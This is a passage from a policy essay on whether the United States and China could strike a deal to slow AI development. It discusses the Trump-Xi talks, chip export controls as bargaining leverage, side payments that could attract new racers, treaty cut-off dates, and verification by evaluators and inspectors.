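Governments don't need permission from a competition authority, but they have agreed on less than the companies have proposed. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Such a channel could help prevent an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it doesn't require either country to develop AI more slowly.

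Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead over China at a year or more, perhaps two, and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is far ahead reasons in much the same way. Trump has also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, so an appeal to shared danger may not persuade him either.

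Chinese state media attacked the companies' proposals. *China Daily* said a global safety framework without China was "not quite global" and compared Amodei's plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The criticism has some basis, since Amodei wants democratic countries to coordinate first and to keep their lead. But state media editorials don't show what terms Beijing would accept in private.

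Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) says Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's official account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue planned for November had taken place by then.

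The two governments had agreed to communicate, and China said they would cooperate more. Neither had announced a limit on AI development or a payment for accepting one.

Analysts had mixed expectations for the next few months. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the economist Guo Shan argued that Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit said Beijing still saw Trump as a check on officials who want a harder line. Both forecasts concern the US-China relationship as a whole, and either could be right without making an AI deal much more likely.

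### Export controls as the opposite of payment

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a summary of press reports, says the tighter rules took effect on the day the presidents met. They require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

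Under a technology-sharing deal, the United States would give China technology in return for restraint. Export controls withhold technology instead, and the November rule restricts remote access to chips. If China broke a deal, remote access would be easier to withdraw than the chips themselves.

Amodei wants Washington to pursue safety talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic argues that these controls have helped the United States and its allies keep a large lead in computing power, and that these countries should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Lawfare calls the controls a cautionary tale because Chinese models came closer to the American frontier during three years of tightening. Both claims could be true, since Anthropic is talking mainly about chips and Lawfare about finished models. It's hard to know how close the Chinese models would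 have come without the controls.

Export controls on chips can be useful in a negotiation because they give the United States something to offer. If China could already buy every American chip, a promise to sell them would be worth nothing. But this works only if the United States is willing to relax the controls when China slows its AI development. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, they give it a reason to build its own chips and no reason to slow down.

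According to CNA, Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer chips have overtaken them. This resembles the arrangement Stafford and Trager describe, in which the leader hands over older technology on a schedule. But Trump didn't say that China would have to hold back in return. If China gets the chips regardless of what it does, the sales may bring in money without slowing the race.

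### The case for a wider bargain

The United States and China make conditional deals on trade. They agreed to a tariff truce in October 2025 and have since extended it to January 10, 2027. China has suspended a ban on exporting minerals such as gallium and germanium to the United States. Each side can withdraw its concessions if the other breaks the deal, and because the truce is short, neither would gain much from a single breach. An AI deal could also proceed in small, renewable steps.

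The payment might have to go from the laggard to the leader. If Chinese officials fear an uncontrolled race more than Trump does, China might offer more reliable mineral supplies in return for a limit that binds both countries. An American president who doesn't believe in the danger could still value the minerals. China has never proposed this publicly, and it might refuse to pay for an agreement that left the United States ahead.

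A country with a large lead can also slow down modestly and stay ahead. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead at today's rate of progress, and Chinese progress continues unchanged. If American developers slowed down by a fifth for two years, the lead would shrink by about five months. If they stopped completely for one year, it would shrink by 12 months. The United States could therefore try a limited slowdown to see how China responds, and still be ahead if China did nothing in return. The lead would shrink less if Chinese developers learn much of what they know from American models, because they would then slow down too.

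The case against is that the trade truce covers losses that both countries can recover from. A government can ship withheld minerals a year later, but it may get no second chance if it loses a decisive AI race. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which is a poor foundation for an agreement that has to outlast Trump's two remaining years in office. The two governments may also disagree about the size of the American lead, as the United States and the Soviet Union probably did about the bomb in 1946. If China believes it is only a few months behind, it may be insulted by a payment that the United States considers generous.

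### Payments that attract more racers

A deal between the United States and China could still fail because of other countries or companies. If a leader pays trailing competitors to hold back, others have a reason to enter the race so that they get paid too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader will pay a total of 40, split equally among its rivals, to be free of competition. If it costs 10 to build an AI project that the leader takes seriously, up to four rivals can cover their costs. If four enter, they spend the whole 40 on becoming a threat, so the payment leaves them no better off and creates more racers. If the cost of entry falls to 4, up to ten rivals can cover their costs.

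The deal also becomes less reliable as the number of rivals grows. If each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 66 percent with four rivals and 35 percent with ten. A rival may also delay signing to demand more, because its refusal could waste what the leader has already paid the others. The assurance contract proposed for the windfall clause would protect the leader from paying before everyone has joined, but the last rival could still raise its price.

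Open-weight models make it cheaper to enter the race, because anyone can download the weights and start from a capable system without paying to train it. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic on the model-routing service OpenRouter in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. That share measures usage, not how close the models are to the frontier, and a newcomer would still need a lot of computing power to go further. But if a Chinese developer publishes a strong model and then accepts payment to stop, the model remains available to everyone who hasn't signed the deal.

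A cut-off date could remove much of the incentive to enter the race. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers, so a country can't gain that status by testing one later. An AI deal could similarly pay only contestants that had a certain amount of computing power before negotiations began. The date would have to be in the past, since announcing a future one would start a rush to qualify.

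Newcomers that expected no payment might still race in the hope of winning. The deal's members would need to make entry harder, and export controls could help. The licensing rules that now keep chips from China could keep them from countries outside an agreement that included China. The United States and China would then have to cooperate against new competitors, including American allies and Chinese companies, and smaller countries could reasonably call this a cartel.

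### What would show that a deal had become possible

The clearest sign that the companies were open to a deal would be a request for the Justice Department to conduct a business review of a specific agreement. A leading developer might offer a laggard computing power for as long as evaluators confirmed that the laggard was staying below an agreed speed of development. The leader would have to accept a limit too, or the deal would simply be a way to get rid of a competitor. If the department approved, the companies would know the government's position on a deal much closer to a side payment than joint safety research is. If no company asked, that would suggest antitrust law isn't the only obstacle.

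Each company would also have to give evaluators enough access to check whether it was holding back. The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A company would be taking a real risk if it showed its unreleased models to evaluators working for a competitor.

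Washington could signal interest in a deal by attaching conditions to a concession it is already considering. It could offer to license Blackwell chips sooner if China put them in declared data centres, let inspectors monitor them and accepted a limit on its largest training runs. Washington would issue the licences in small batches and stop if China broke the limit. China would probably ask to inspect American data centres in return, and Washington's response would show whether it wanted a deal or only to restrict China.

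Beijing could let foreign inspectors count the chips in one large data centre, or ask its developers to delay publishing their most capable open-weight model while talks continued. Either step would require China to give something up, unlike a general statement in favour of human control. Outsiders could also easily check that a release had been delayed if the developer had already announced a date.

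An offer would be even more convincing if it could survive a change of leadership. In the United States, that probably means legislation with support from both parties, since a president acting alone can cancel chip licences that were granted without Congress.
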